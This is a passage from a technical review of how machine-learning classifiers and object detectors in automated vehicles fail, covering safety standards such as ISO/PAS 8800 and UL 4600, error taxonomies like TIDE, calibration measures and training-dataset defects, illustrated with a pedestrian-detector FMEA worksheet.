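The system is acceptable if 1 − λ exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. Burton warns that λ gives every sampled input the same weight, although some inputs are much more common on the road than others. Suppose that the detector fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs by day and 10 in 1,000 at night. In a test set with 10 per cent night images, λ is 0.0019. If a car does 40 per cent of its driving at night, its failure rate is 0.0046. A threshold of 0.997 allows a rate of 0.003, so the detector would pass the test and still be too dangerous for that car. (These figures are invented.)

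For this reason Burton does not consider a measured failure rate sufficient evidence. He wants developers to examine the insufficiencies as well, including how the errors are distributed. Ten misses in a row can leave a pedestrian undetected until it is too late to brake, while ten scattered over an hour may do no harm because the next image usually corrects each one.

#### Burton's worksheet for a pedestrian detector

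Burton used a table resembling an FMEA worksheet to apply the model to a pedestrian detector. Four of the table's rows are shown here in simplified wording.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure | Operation-time measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification; too little human oversight | Balanced training set | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification; too little human oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
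| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Training on deliberately altered images | Proof that small changes cannot alter the output |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Distribution shift | None | Detection of inputs unlike the training data |

(A model generalises if it also works on images it was not trained on.)

The table shows that one cause can lead to several errors and one error can have several causes. It also lists measures for each row and, in the original, a metric for nearly every measure. But its causes are so broad that an engineer would still have to find out what specifically went wrong. "Underspecification", for example, could mean that nobody defined "pedestrian" or that nobody asked for night images.

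Burton is not entirely consistent about what counts as a failure mode. He puts "failure modes" in brackets after "insufficiencies" when describing the method, but the table starts with the errors seen at the output. The error should go in the failure-mode column, since an insufficiency is a property of the model that isn't visible at the output. The worksheet described earlier has no column for insufficiencies, so they have to go with the cause.

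He also writes that there may be no effective operation-time measure for missed pedestrians, but the table lists one in both rows that cover them. The text is safer to rely on, because a post-processor can check a false box and reject it, but a missed pedestrian leaves no box to check, so the post-processor needs another source, such as radar.

The paper reports no experiments or failure counts. Burton says researchers still have to establish, partly by measuring correlations, how causes lead to insufficiencies and then to failures. The model is therefore a good way to organize causes, but not evidence that any particular cause matters.

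### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Burton recommended that the standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, refer to a causal model. The published ISO/PAS 8800 includes one, which ISO describes in the introduction as a way to understand where functional insufficiencies come from and as the starting point for safety requirements and measures to reduce risk.

The PAS ("publicly available specification") covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, with a focus on machine learning. It is 172 pages long, and ISO sells it for 227 Swiss francs.

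Clause 6.7 sets out the causal model in three parts: the cause-and-effect chain, the root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. The free preview includes these headings but not the text under them. The root cause classes begin on page 26 and the next part begins on page 27, so the section is too short for a long catalogue with examples and frequencies. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, says the chain is used to identify the root causes of functional insufficiencies, whether in performance or specification.

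Clause 13 deals with safety analysis and takes up about six pages. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise its aims as finding safety-related faults and AI errors, analysing their causes, and developing measures against them. They give six suitable methods:

- FMEA
- fault tree analysis
- event tree analysis, which follows the possible consequences of an event
- HAZOP, which uses guide words
- Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities for linked events
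- STPA, which looks for unsafe commands in a control system

Engineers thus have a choice of method, and FMEA is one option among several.

ISO marks all eight annexes as informative, so a company can ignore them and still conform. The annexes list some causes together with their remedies. In the ISO draft of August 2024, for example, Annex G has headings for data outside the training distribution and for distributional shift, each followed by the words "and its mitigation". An engineer could copy both causes into the cause column of a worksheet.

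The requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 concern the search for causes. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, restates many of them in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), written for the British Standards Institution. Each refined safety requirement must trace back to an external requirement or assumption, or to a possible root cause or triggering condition. Developers must also analyse their datasets for insufficiencies, and determine their root causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement. A team must therefore look for root causes to conform, but it may still conform if it misses one.

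#### The traffic-sign example

Hawkins worked through the process for a model that finds traffic signs in camera images. The first safety requirement is that the model must detect stop signs in the right place in 95 per cent of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres. Another requires the position to be accurate to 1.2 metres.

The 95 per cent requirement shows how easily an insufficiency of specification can arise. If developers count all frames together, a model that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, but always misses the twentieth, meets the requirement. A car with this model would drive past one stop sign in twenty. A second requirement, on false detections, forbids detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this permits false detections in 99 per cent of frames. Hawkins presumably meant that the model must correctly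 report no sign in more than 99 per cent of frames without one. Burton's contract would help with the missed signs, because a guarantee can limit consecutive misses.

To find conditions that might trigger a failure, Hawkins lists six features of the operating domain, each with several levels.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
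| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins calls this list simplified, but it gives 1,728 combinations. The original data had about 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign, and one image of every class under every combination would take 74,304. Some combinations cannot occur, and Hawkins requires data only for the viable ones. Still, a short list of prompts can produce more cases than a team can photograph or enter in a worksheet.

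The team therefore has to decide which conditions deserve most attention. In the example, domain experts suggested combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The tests then simulated fog by adding haze to the images, and the chosen model reached the required accuracy up to a haze level of 0.5. Beyond that level, fog is a known triggering condition. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the developers to report such a limit to the people who design the rest of the car, who might, for example, lower the car's speed limit in fog.

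This example is useful evidence that the process can turn a general prompt into a measured limit, but it is only one example, and Hawkins points out that it doesn't address all of the requirements. It has no separate part for the clause 13 safety analysis, so it doesn't show what a finished FMEA under ISO/PAS 8800 would look like.

### Risk factors in TR 5469

TR 5469 is not specific to vehicles. It is a technical report, so it has no requirements. ISO/IEC wrote it to make developers aware of what can go wrong when AI performs a safety function. Clause 8 lists risk factors under six headings. The free sample ends before that clause, but the headings show that the factors would fit into a worksheet in very different ways. The right-hand column below applies the factors to the pedestrian detector.

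| Risk factor | Place in the detector's worksheet |
|---|---|
| Level of automation and control | Effects: a missed pedestrian is more dangerous if no driver is watching the road |
| Transparency and explainability | Detection of failures: an opaque model is harder to diagnose |
| Environment: complexity, vague specifications, change | Causes |
| Deliberately harmful inputs | Causes |
| AI hardware | Causes, usually in the row for the computer |
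| Maturity of the technology | Comments: there is less past experience to draw on |

Three of the six headings are reasons to be more careful, as the term "risk factor" suggests, rather than causes of a missed pedestrian. A team should not copy all six into the cause column. The heading on environments also covers learning from the environment, which does not apply because the detector's parameters stay fixed after release.

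In the introduction, which is free to read, ISO/IEC warns that a model will be incorrect if its training data do not cover important cases. Adding data that mostly show common situations can also make the model worse, because it may then neglect rare but critical ones. For example, a team could run into this problem if it responded to each missed pedestrian by adding another thousand hours of daytime driving data.

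#### A call for FMEA with few instructions

TR 5469 also has a clause on process FMEA for "offline training", meaning training that ends before the model goes into service. The clause starts on page 40 and is about a page long at most, since the first annex starts on page 41. Schmitt and colleagues, who developed the ML FMEA, say the clause provides little guidance.

They found a similar gap in ISO 21448. Section D.2.5 describes the need for an "analysis of off-line training process of machine learning algorithms". This is important for a vehicle standard because it extends the analysis beyond the finished part to the work that produced the model. But the section is in an informative annex. ISO has since aligned the ideas of Annex D.2 with those of ISO/PAS 8800 and added guidance on safety requirements, safety analysis and evidence, so a team starting now should begin with the newer document.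 Worksheet rows for the training process are available in the ML FMEA, whose eleven steps were an attempt to supply what the standards lacked.

ISO and IEC have also been preparing a successor to TR 5469, called ISO/IEC TS 22440. In 2025, they planned three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements. Drafts can change, so engineers should check the specification's current stage in ISO's catalogue before citing it in a contract.

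### Prompts, arguments and examples

UL 4600 comes closest to a checklist. A company that follows it writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that its product is acceptably safe. The standard has long lists of points the argument should address, graded from mandatory to recommended. Schmitt and colleagues quote several on machine learning. For example, the company should show that it used acceptable data for training and testing, that it applied suitable engineering rigour in using safety-related tools and techniques, and that the learned function performs acceptably when the data varies.

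An engineer can reverse these prompts to get possible causes. "Training shall use acceptable data" becomes "the training data were not acceptable", and the team then asks in what way. For the detector, the answer might be too few night images. The prompt ensures that someone asks the question, but the answer depends on the team's knowledge of its own data. UL 4600 is therefore more like the guide words of the ML FMEA than a hardware handbook's table of failure modes.

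AMLAS also leads to a safety argument, but it follows the order of development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as free guidance for models that learn from labelled examples before release. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage has an argument pattern that developers complete with their own evidence. The traffic-sign example follows much the same order.

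AMLAS treats causes of failure as reasons why an argument might not hold. For example, developers may claim that their data represent the roads where the cars will drive, and a reviewer may object that all the images came from one city. That objection is a possible cause of failure and belongs on the worksheet even if the developers later answer it. AMLAS calls for a justification at each stage, which helps reviewers find such objections, but it does not list known defects or give their frequencies.

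BS/AAMI 34971:2023 is a joint British and American guide to applying ISO 14971, the general risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. It gives examples of hazards and the events that lead from them to harm, on topics including data management, bias, privacy and security, systems that keep changing in use, and users who trust the output too much (overtrust). Overtrust has no counterpart among the causes in Burton's table. If a model marks a harmless shadow as a tumour, the patient comes to no harm when a physician notices the error, but the same output can lead to an unnecessary operation if the physician has stopped checking. In the hospital's worksheet, overtrust is therefore a cause of wrong interpretation, not of the model's own error.

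For aviation, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets objectives for "learning assurance", such as defining the operating domain, checking that the data are complete and representative, and verifying the trained model. For many objectives, it describes how a company could show that it has met them. As with UL 4600, failing to meet an objective can be listed as a possible cause of failure, but EASA did not write the paper as a catalogue of failures.

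### Why the standards have no closed list

ISO says in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that AI's uses are so varied, and the technology changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO therefore concentrates on principles that help each project build its own safety argument.

Causes of failure differ between applications, which is a good reason not to tell companies that they are safe once they have dealt with a fixed list. For a pedestrian detector, the list may include low sun and black coats, while a warehouse sorting machine has trouble with shiny packaging. A list covering both would contain many entries irrelevant to each and would still leave something out. Burton expects no single set of methods and metrics to suit every application, although he thinks proven sets may emerge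 for particular ones.

ISO's reason would still allow an open list. A committee could publish fifty known causes, require every team to consider them, and state that there may be others. UL 4600 does something similar with its prompts. Without such a list, two teams can apply the same causal model to the same detector and find different causes. An assessor can check that each team did an analysis, but has no common minimum to compare the results with. Inexperienced teams are affected most, because a heading such as "root cause" is of little help to someone who has never seen a badly labelled dataset.

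Either approach can become outdated. By June 2026, eighteen months after publishing ISO/PAS 8800, ISO had listed it as due for revision. A general chain from cause to hazardous output will probably survive several revisions. A list of specific causes would need more frequent changes, and companies might have to repeat part of their analysis each time a binding entry changed. Putting the list in an informative annex or a separate guide avoids this problem, but a company under time pressure is then free to skip it.

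## What kinds of wrong output can a classifier or an object detector give?

The standards leave each team to find its own causes of failure. Wrong outputs are easier to list, because a team can describe one without knowing what caused it. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) therefore starts from wrong outputs. The weaknesses inside an automated car vary widely in nature and origin, and classifying them takes detailed knowledge of its hardware and software. A wrong output is easier to classify, because it comes from one of a few major functions, such as perception or path planning.

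It is less obvious how many different wrong outputs the failure-mode column needs.

### The case for a single failure mode

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that learned components can have some faults that ordinary software lacks, in the training set, the learning algorithm and the topology of a neural network (how its units connect). They argued that such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, so it causes one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. Most software failures take the same form, so Salay and colleagues saw no need to analyse the failures of learned components differently.

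This argument helps correct catalogues that list causes, such as overfitting, as failure modes. But a team that writes only "wrong output" in the failure-mode column will have trouble filling in the rest of the row.

If the pedestrian detector misses someone, the car may hit that person. If it instead puts a box around a shadow, the car may brake hard with nothing in its way, and the car behind may run into it. The two errors need separate severity ratings.

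They also need separate failure rates. Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 50 people and outputs 30 false boxes. The team then lowers the score that a box needs to reach the braking controller. Now the detector misses 20 people and outputs 60 false boxes. The total is 80 errors both times, although the second setting is much safer for pedestrians. (These figures are invented.)

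False detections and missed detections also differ in their controls. Salay and colleagues suggest filtering out false detections using known facts about pedestrians, such as that they are less than 9 feet tall. Neither this rule nor the post-processing in Burton's model helps when the detector misses a pedestrian.

A sensible policy is to split a failure mode whenever its parts differ in effect, rate or control, and to stop when they no longer do.

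### Mix-ups between classes

A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list. Developers usually present its errors in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each output. The invented example below covers 1,000 small images cut from street scenes.

| True class | Output "pedestrian" | Output "cyclist" | Output "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 270 | 10 | 20 |
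| Cyclist | 15 | 80 | 5 |
| Neither | 12 | 3 | 585 |

The cells on the diagonal hold the correct outputs, and each of the other six cells is a possible failure mode. The classifier's accuracy is 93.5 per cent. Its recall for pedestrians, the share of real pedestrians that it labels correctly, is 270 out of 300, or 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of "pedestrian" labels that are right, is 270 out of 297, or about 91 per cent.

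A confusion matrix can show that a model fails differently from how its developers assumed. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) compared five ways of identifying the object a person is looking at. The matrices showed that the weaker methods mostly failed to assign any class to the object, which is a recall problem, and rarely confused one class with another. More training on distinguishing similar classes would therefore have helped them little.

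A classifier with K classes can mistake one class for another in K × (K − 1) ways. The traffic-sign example has 43 classes and therefore 1,806 possible mix-ups, far too many for a worksheet.

In 2019 Salay, Angus and Czarnecki published a version of FMEA for classifiers, called classification FMEA or CFMEA, which can help to decide which mix-ups matter. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify the failure modes and risk levels of a car's perception models. Its central measure is the "incurred severity" of an error, which Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, explain as a difference:

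incurred severity = worst-case severity of the car's action, given the model's output − worst-case severity of its action, given the correct output.

Suppose a car passes cyclists at 40 kilometres per hour and pedestrians at 20. If the worst case for a pedestrian rates 9 at the higher speed and 4 at the lower, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist has an incurred severity of 5. Mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian only makes the car slower, so its incurred severity is probably zero or less. The two errors have similar counts in the matrix above, 10 and 15, but only the first needs urgent attention. If a car treats vans and lorries identically, confusing them has no incurred severity, and a team can put all such harmless errors in one row.

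To calculate incurred severity, the team needs to know how the car acts on each label, and a supplier who sells only the detector may not know this. Hoss and colleagues add that the method does not yet cover missed objects or wrong positions and speeds. To turn severity into risk, the team would also need to know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

### Errors with boxes

A detector can output any number of boxes for one image, so a confusion matrix is not enough to describe its errors. Software first has to match each box to a person, using the intersection over union (IoU). This is the area shared by the predicted and the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

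Hoss and colleagues describe three kinds of error. The system can be wrong about whether an object exists, about its class, or about its state, such as its position or speed. Under the draft of UL 4600 that they reviewed, manufacturers should measure at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects, which are both errors about existence. Manufacturers may add other measures.

#### Four kinds of false detection

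In 2012, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, introduced a finer division of false detections. They used a collection of about 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr, with labels for 20 kinds of object. They counted a box as correct if it had the right class, an IoU of at least 0.5, and no better box for the same object. They sorted the other boxes in this order:

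1. *Localisation error.* The box has an IoU of 0.1 to 0.5 with an object of the right class, or it is a second box for an object that already has one.
2. *Confusion with a similar object.* It has an IoU of at least 0.1 with an object from a similar class, such as a cat for a dog detector.
3. *Confusion with a dissimilar object.* It has an IoU of at least 0.1 with some other labelled object. One bottle detector often picked out people because their outlines are similar.
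4. *Confusion with background.* This covers everything else.

The table gives the percentages for one of the two detectors they tested, counting only its most confident false detections.

| Object | Localisation | Similar object | Dissimilar object | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 56 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Vehicles | 36 | 30 | 11 | 23 |
| Animals | 17 | 51 | 10 | 22 |
| Furniture | 19 | 17 | 35 | 29 |

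Both detectors are much older than the deep networks in today's cars, so these percentages are unsuitable for a worksheet. The table still shows that error shares may not carry over from one application to another, since the same method's errors were mostly badly placed boxes for people and mostly mix-ups for animals.

The division also depends on a hand-made list of similar classes. Hoiem and colleagues put people and animals in one group, and bicycles and vehicles in another. Mistaking a bicycle for a person therefore counts as a "dissimilar" error, although the two are easy to confuse on a street.

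They analysed missed objects separately, by size, viewpoint and how much of each object was hidden. Typically, about 40 per cent of objects had no detection, even one with very low confidence. On a worksheet, size and viewpoint are triggering conditions rather than failure modes.

#### The six types of TIDE

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) covers both false and missed detections in one scheme. TIDE is a free program that compares a detector's output with the labels and needs no information about the model. The examples here assume a detector that finds both pedestrians and cyclists.

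| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A well-placed box around a cyclist has the label "pedestrian". |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | The box covers only a pedestrian's head and shoulders. |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "pedestrian" box covers only a cyclist's front wheel. |
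| Duplicate | Right class and IoU of at least 0.5, but a higher-scoring box already matches the object | One pedestrian has two boxes. |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | The box surrounds a shadow. |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | A pedestrian has no box at all. |

Bolya and colleagues dropped the distinction between similar and dissimilar objects because many datasets have no list of similar classes. They also created a separate type for boxes that have both a wrong class and a poor position. Hoiem and colleagues had counted these boxes as confusion.

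The definitions can overlap in a crowded scene. Suppose a "pedestrian" box covers a pedestrian and a cyclist side by side, with an IoU of 0.3 for the pedestrian and 0.6 for the cyclist. The box counts as both a localisation error and a classification error. A team that counts errors by hand needs a rule for which type takes priority, or two analysts may get different totals.

### The effect of the IoU limits

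Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size, shifted sideways. Each box has an area of 20,000 square pixels.

| Shift | Shared area | Area covered together | IoU | Result in TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.33 | One localisation error |
| 90 pixels | 2,000 | 38,000 | 0.05 | One background error and one missed object |

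For a sideways shift of d pixels, the IoU is (100 − d) ÷ (100 + d). The box counts as correct up to a shift of 33 pixels and as a localisation error from 34 to 81. At 82 pixels, the IoU drops below 0.1 and TIDE records two errors instead of one. A worksheet based on these counts would have another missed pedestrian, even though the detector's output is almost the same at 81 and 82 pixels.

The direction of the shift also matters. If the box moves 50 pixels up instead of sideways, the IoU is 0.6 and the box counts as correct.

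None of these limits is based on the car's requirements. If the pedestrian is half a metre wide, a shift of 90 pixels is 45 centimetres, and the controller may well brake in time. A team that gives every "missed" entry in TIDE a severity of 10 will rate this one too high. The team should set its own limit in metres, based on what the braking controller can tolerate.

Hoss and colleagues describe another solution, based on a set of formal rules for safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A "safety-critical miss" is a situation that is dangerous under the rules but that the car perceives as safe. A "safety-critical ghost" is a safe situation that the car perceives as dangerous. With these definitions, nobody has to decide whether a pedestrian was missed or detected in the wrong place. However, both terms describe what an error leads to, so they fit the effect column better than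 the failure-mode column. Hoss and colleagues knew of no demonstration of this approach on real data.

#### How much each type matters

Counting errors gives a low-confidence box the same weight as a high-confidence one, so Bolya and colleagues measured how much each type of error lowers a detector's overall score, the mean average precision (mAP). This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all confidence levels and classes. For each type, they corrected only those errors and measured how much the mAP rose.

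The table shows their results for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The three columns differ in the IoU a box needs to count as correct.

| | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 61.7 | 49.7 | 12.0 |
| Gain from correcting classification | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Gain from correcting localisation | 6.2 | 18.1 | 55.1 |
| Gain from correcting both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
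| Gain from removing duplicates | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gain from removing background errors | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Gain from correcting missed objects | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

At an IoU limit of 0.5, missed objects are the biggest problem, but at 0.9 localisation errors outweigh all other types, even though the detector's boxes are the same. Anyone who reports the shares of error types should therefore also state the IoU limit.

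The gains are not failure rates, and they do not add up to the difference between the mAP and 100, because correcting several error types together helps more than correcting each alone. An older COCO tool corrected the types one after another. Bolya and colleagues found that this exaggerated the types corrected last, so background errors looked more important than they were. Swapping the order of two corrections changed the results drastically.

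The mix of errors also depends on the dataset. Background errors dominated on the photographs Hoiem and colleagues used, but almost disappeared on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with very thorough labels. Missed objects were a large problem on Cityscapes because many objects are small. Some background errors in other collections are probably detections of real objects that nobody labelled. Bolya and colleagues checked Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors on COCO and attributed 50 to bad labels. For localisation errors, the figure was 30 out of 100. Other cases were ambiguous, such as whether a mannequin or a reflection should count as a person. An engineer should look at a sample of the images before entering any of these counts as model failures.

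#### A type of error is not a cause

The name of an error type does not always identify its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that localisation errors in object detectors came mainly from the part that assigns classes, rather than the part that positions boxes. This can happen when a detector produces a well-placed box but gives it a low score, so that only a worse box survives. In that case, improving how the detector positions boxes would not address the cause of the error.

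Many detectors have a final step that deletes a box if it overlaps too much with a better one. Duplicates can remain if this step allows too much overlap. Bolya and colleagues found the most duplicates in a detector called FCOS, which allowed an overlap of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.5. The developers could change this setting without retraining the model.

### Errors that one image does not show

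The braking controller receives a stream of boxes, which can be faulty even when most of the boxes are good. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, therefore consider patterns of misperception across whole drives as well as in single frames. For the pedestrian detector, at least three such failures deserve their own rows in the worksheet.

An object detector can output a box too late. If it has 100 milliseconds for each image but takes 180, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels another 1.1 metres before the controller can react. The box may still match the label perfectly, so a test on stored images will not reveal the problem.

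A box can also flicker, appearing in some images and not in others. Suppose the controller brakes only after it receives a box in three consecutive images. A detector that finds the pedestrian in two of every three images would never trigger the brakes, despite a recall of 67 per cent. Another detector with a recall of only 50 per cent would trigger them if its boxes came in one unbroken run.

Finally, the car can lose track of a person. Tracking software links the boxes in successive images to estimate where each pedestrian is going. If two people cross paths and the software swaps them, it may predict that someone stepping into the road is walking away from it. TIDE would find no error because every box is still in the right place.

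Researchers have had fewer tools for analysing failures in video than in single images. *TIVE* (2022) introduced an error-analysis toolbox for video instance segmentation, in which a model outlines each object and follows it through a video. Earlier work had mostly examined what makes tracking difficult, or errors in recognising human actions and relations between objects.

#### Wrong confidence

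A detector's output includes scores, and the Bosch list and Burton's guarantees both cover the reliability of these scores. Hoss and colleagues describe how developers can measure it by sorting boxes into groups with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of correct boxes. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference, weighted by group size, and the *maximum calibration error* is the largest difference. Suppose 100 boxes have an average score of 0.85 and 70 are correct, while 300 boxes have an average score of 0.55 and 150 are correct. The differences are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.075 and the maximum is 0.15.

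A single box cannot show that a detector is poorly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated detector gets about 15 of every 100 boxes that it scores at 0.85 wrong. The worksheet row therefore needs a requirement that applies to a large set of outputs, such as a limit on the maximum calibration error.

Outputs that are both confident and wrong matter most for safety, because they give the rest of the car no sign of an error. Hoss and colleagues describe a measure of such outputs, the *remaining error rate*, which is the share of all results that are above a confidence threshold but incorrect.

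TIDE's six error types do not include wrong confidence, although Bolya and colleagues recognise that it lowers the mAP. Instead, it affects the weights of the other types. In one comparison, a variant of Mask R-CNN adjusted each object's confidence score to reflect the expected quality of its outline. The weight of localisation errors fell from 9.3 to 7.8, but background errors rose from 4.5 to 5.1 and classification errors from 3.1 to 3.6. The overall score rose by only 0.2, so it would not have shown these changes on its own.

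A team should also check what a confidence score measures. One method in *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* used the model SAM2 to outline the object before another step classified it. SAM2 often gave high confidence scores to outlines of the wrong thing, such as part of an object instead of the whole. The score measured confidence in the outline, so a monitor that relied on it would have missed the failure.

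### Content and timing

Late boxes and wrong labels both fit an older, more general scheme. In their work on dependable computing, Avižienis and colleagues also divided failures by what is wrong with the service. As Campean and colleagues summarise it, the content can be wrong, the timing can be early or late, or the service can halt or behave erratically.

Campean and colleagues used this scheme to adapt the seven function failure types of the 2019 FMEA handbook to AI. They distinguish *continuous* outputs, which are quantities such as a distance in metres, from *categorical* outputs, which take one of a fixed set of values, such as the speed limit on a sign.

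For categorical outputs, they dropped "degraded function" and "exceeding function". These terms describe differences of degree, such as a pump delivering slightly too much water, whereas a classifier that reads a speed limit of 50 as 80 has simply given the wrong value. They classify a wrong value as "partial function", which is an odd name because the car has misread the sign, not partly read it.

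They also added an eighth type, "early function". Without it, one team might record an early output as "unintended function" and another as "intermittent function". The new type also prompts engineers to consider a failure they might otherwise overlook, such as a car applying a new speed limit well before it reaches the sign.

Their comparison with the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues gives the following grid for categorical outputs.

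| Content | On time | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No failure | Unintended or early function | No function or intermittent function |
| Incorrect | Partial function | Unintended or early function | Unintended function |
| None | No function | No function | No function |

(In the original, the abbreviation EF stands for "exceeding function" in the list of types but apparently for "early function" in the grid.)

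The grid covers every case, because content must be correct, incorrect or absent, but some cells are unclear. For example, an output that never comes cannot be early. A correct output that comes late is "intermittent function" if the system can compensate for the delay and "no function" if the delay is serious. To choose between them, an engineer has to consider the effect while naming the failure mode, which Campean and colleagues consider bad practice. They recommend grading delays in the specification beforehand. For the pedestrian detector, the specification could define 100 to 150 milliseconds as a minor delay and anything longer as no output.

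Campean and colleagues tried the types on a cruise control that adjusts the car's speed to traffic signs. Drivers had complained that such systems missed signs or braked sharply after detecting an incorrect low limit. The sign reader outputs a speed limit and the distance to where it begins, and must finish before the next image arrives. The limit is categorical and the distance is continuous, so "exceeding function" applies only to the distance, for example when the system reads the limit correctly but overestimates the distance. This worked example shows that the types produce sensible entries, but Campean and colleagues did not compare the entries with a record of real failures.

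Most of the pedestrian detector's failures also fit the types. A missed pedestrian is "no function", a box around a shadow is "unintended function", a flickering box is "intermittent function" and a late box is "delayed function". The types work less well for the rest. A misplaced box and a wrong class would both be "partial function", although a team will want to measure the first in metres and count the second in a confusion matrix. A second box around the same person and an overconfident score don't clearly fit any type. For these four failures, the engineer needs the more specific entries from TIDE and from tests of calibration.

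## In what ways can a training dataset be defective?

When the pedestrian detector misses people at night, its training images may be the cause. Engineers can list defects in a dataset by writing down the properties a good dataset should have and negating each one, or by applying guide words to the parts of a particular dataset.

### Negating the required properties

ISO/PAS 8800 has a set of safety properties for datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine and notes that an application may need others. The table's example defects for completeness and independence come from that paper, and the other seven were added for illustration.

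| Property | Example of a defect |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The boxes are consistently 20 pixels too wide. |
| Completeness | There are no night images, although the car will drive at night. |
| Correctness | A cyclist has the label "pedestrian". |
| Independence | Successive frames of one video are in both the training set and the test set. |
| Integrity | A failed transfer has corrupted some of the image files. |
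| Representativeness | Nine out of ten images come from one city, but the car is for sale all over the country. |
| Temporality | The images are older than the first electric scooters. |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which camera recorded a batch of images. |
| Verifiability | The requirement is "enough rain", which nobody can check. |

A team can produce such a list quickly, but each entry is broad. "Incomplete" could mean that there are no night images or that there are too few obstacles close to the car, and each gap needs different recording drives. Some of the defects also don't make the detector worse. If nobody knows which camera recorded a batch, the images may still be good, but if one camera turns out to be faulty, the team can't tell which images to remove. Poor traceability therefore affects the detection column of the detector's worksheet and is not a cause of missed pedestrians.

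The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance*, now in version 4.0, lists properties for data in safety-related systems generally. Completeness is both on this list and among the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. The guidance also includes three properties that are not among those nine: analysability, explainability and a "Goldilocks" property, added in version 3.4, which requires neither too much nor too little data.

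The Goldilocks property is useful because negating it gives two defects, too little data and too much. TR 5469's warning about adding more common situations concerns too much data. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance also covers real incidents, such as 43,000 people with Covid-19 wrongly receiving negative test results. However, the guidance leaves out most of the hazards of heavily data-driven systems, because these arise in the algorithm, the whole system or society. A team can use the guidance to check how it stores and passes on data, but needs another source to check the content of a training set.

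### Applying guide words to a dataset

Abbaspour and colleagues list the guide words "no", "less" and "wrong" for a HAZOP of a dataset, and give missing night-time pedestrian data as their example. Their table applies each guide word to four parts of an invented pedestrian dataset.

| Part of the dataset | No | Less | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | The cars recorded only in office hours. | There are 200 night images, all from streets with lamps. | The team darkened daytime images, which still have daytime shadows. |
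| Children | Nobody recorded near a school. | Nearly all the children are holding an adult's hand. | The team shrank images of adults, who have different proportions. |
| People within 10 metres | The drivers always stopped further away. | All the examples come from one car park. | The lens blurs anything that close. |
| Recording time | The field is empty. | Only one of two cameras stores the time. | The clock was 12 hours out. |

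The "no" column is the easiest to check, since a search for night images returns nothing. Defects in the other two columns are harder to spot because the search returns images, and somebody has to look at them to notice the street lamps or odd shadows.

*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023) proposes a full FMEA of the dataset. It points out that most checks compare the number of examples of each attribute with an expected number, but don't account for how dangerous a shortage would be. In a data FMEA, the team starts from the hazards of the whole system and works out how a fault in each attribute, source or signal would affect the model. The team does this before collecting any data so that it can prioritise the attributes that matter most for safety. For the detector, a shortage of people on unlit roads would rank above a shortage of people carrying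 umbrellas in daylight.

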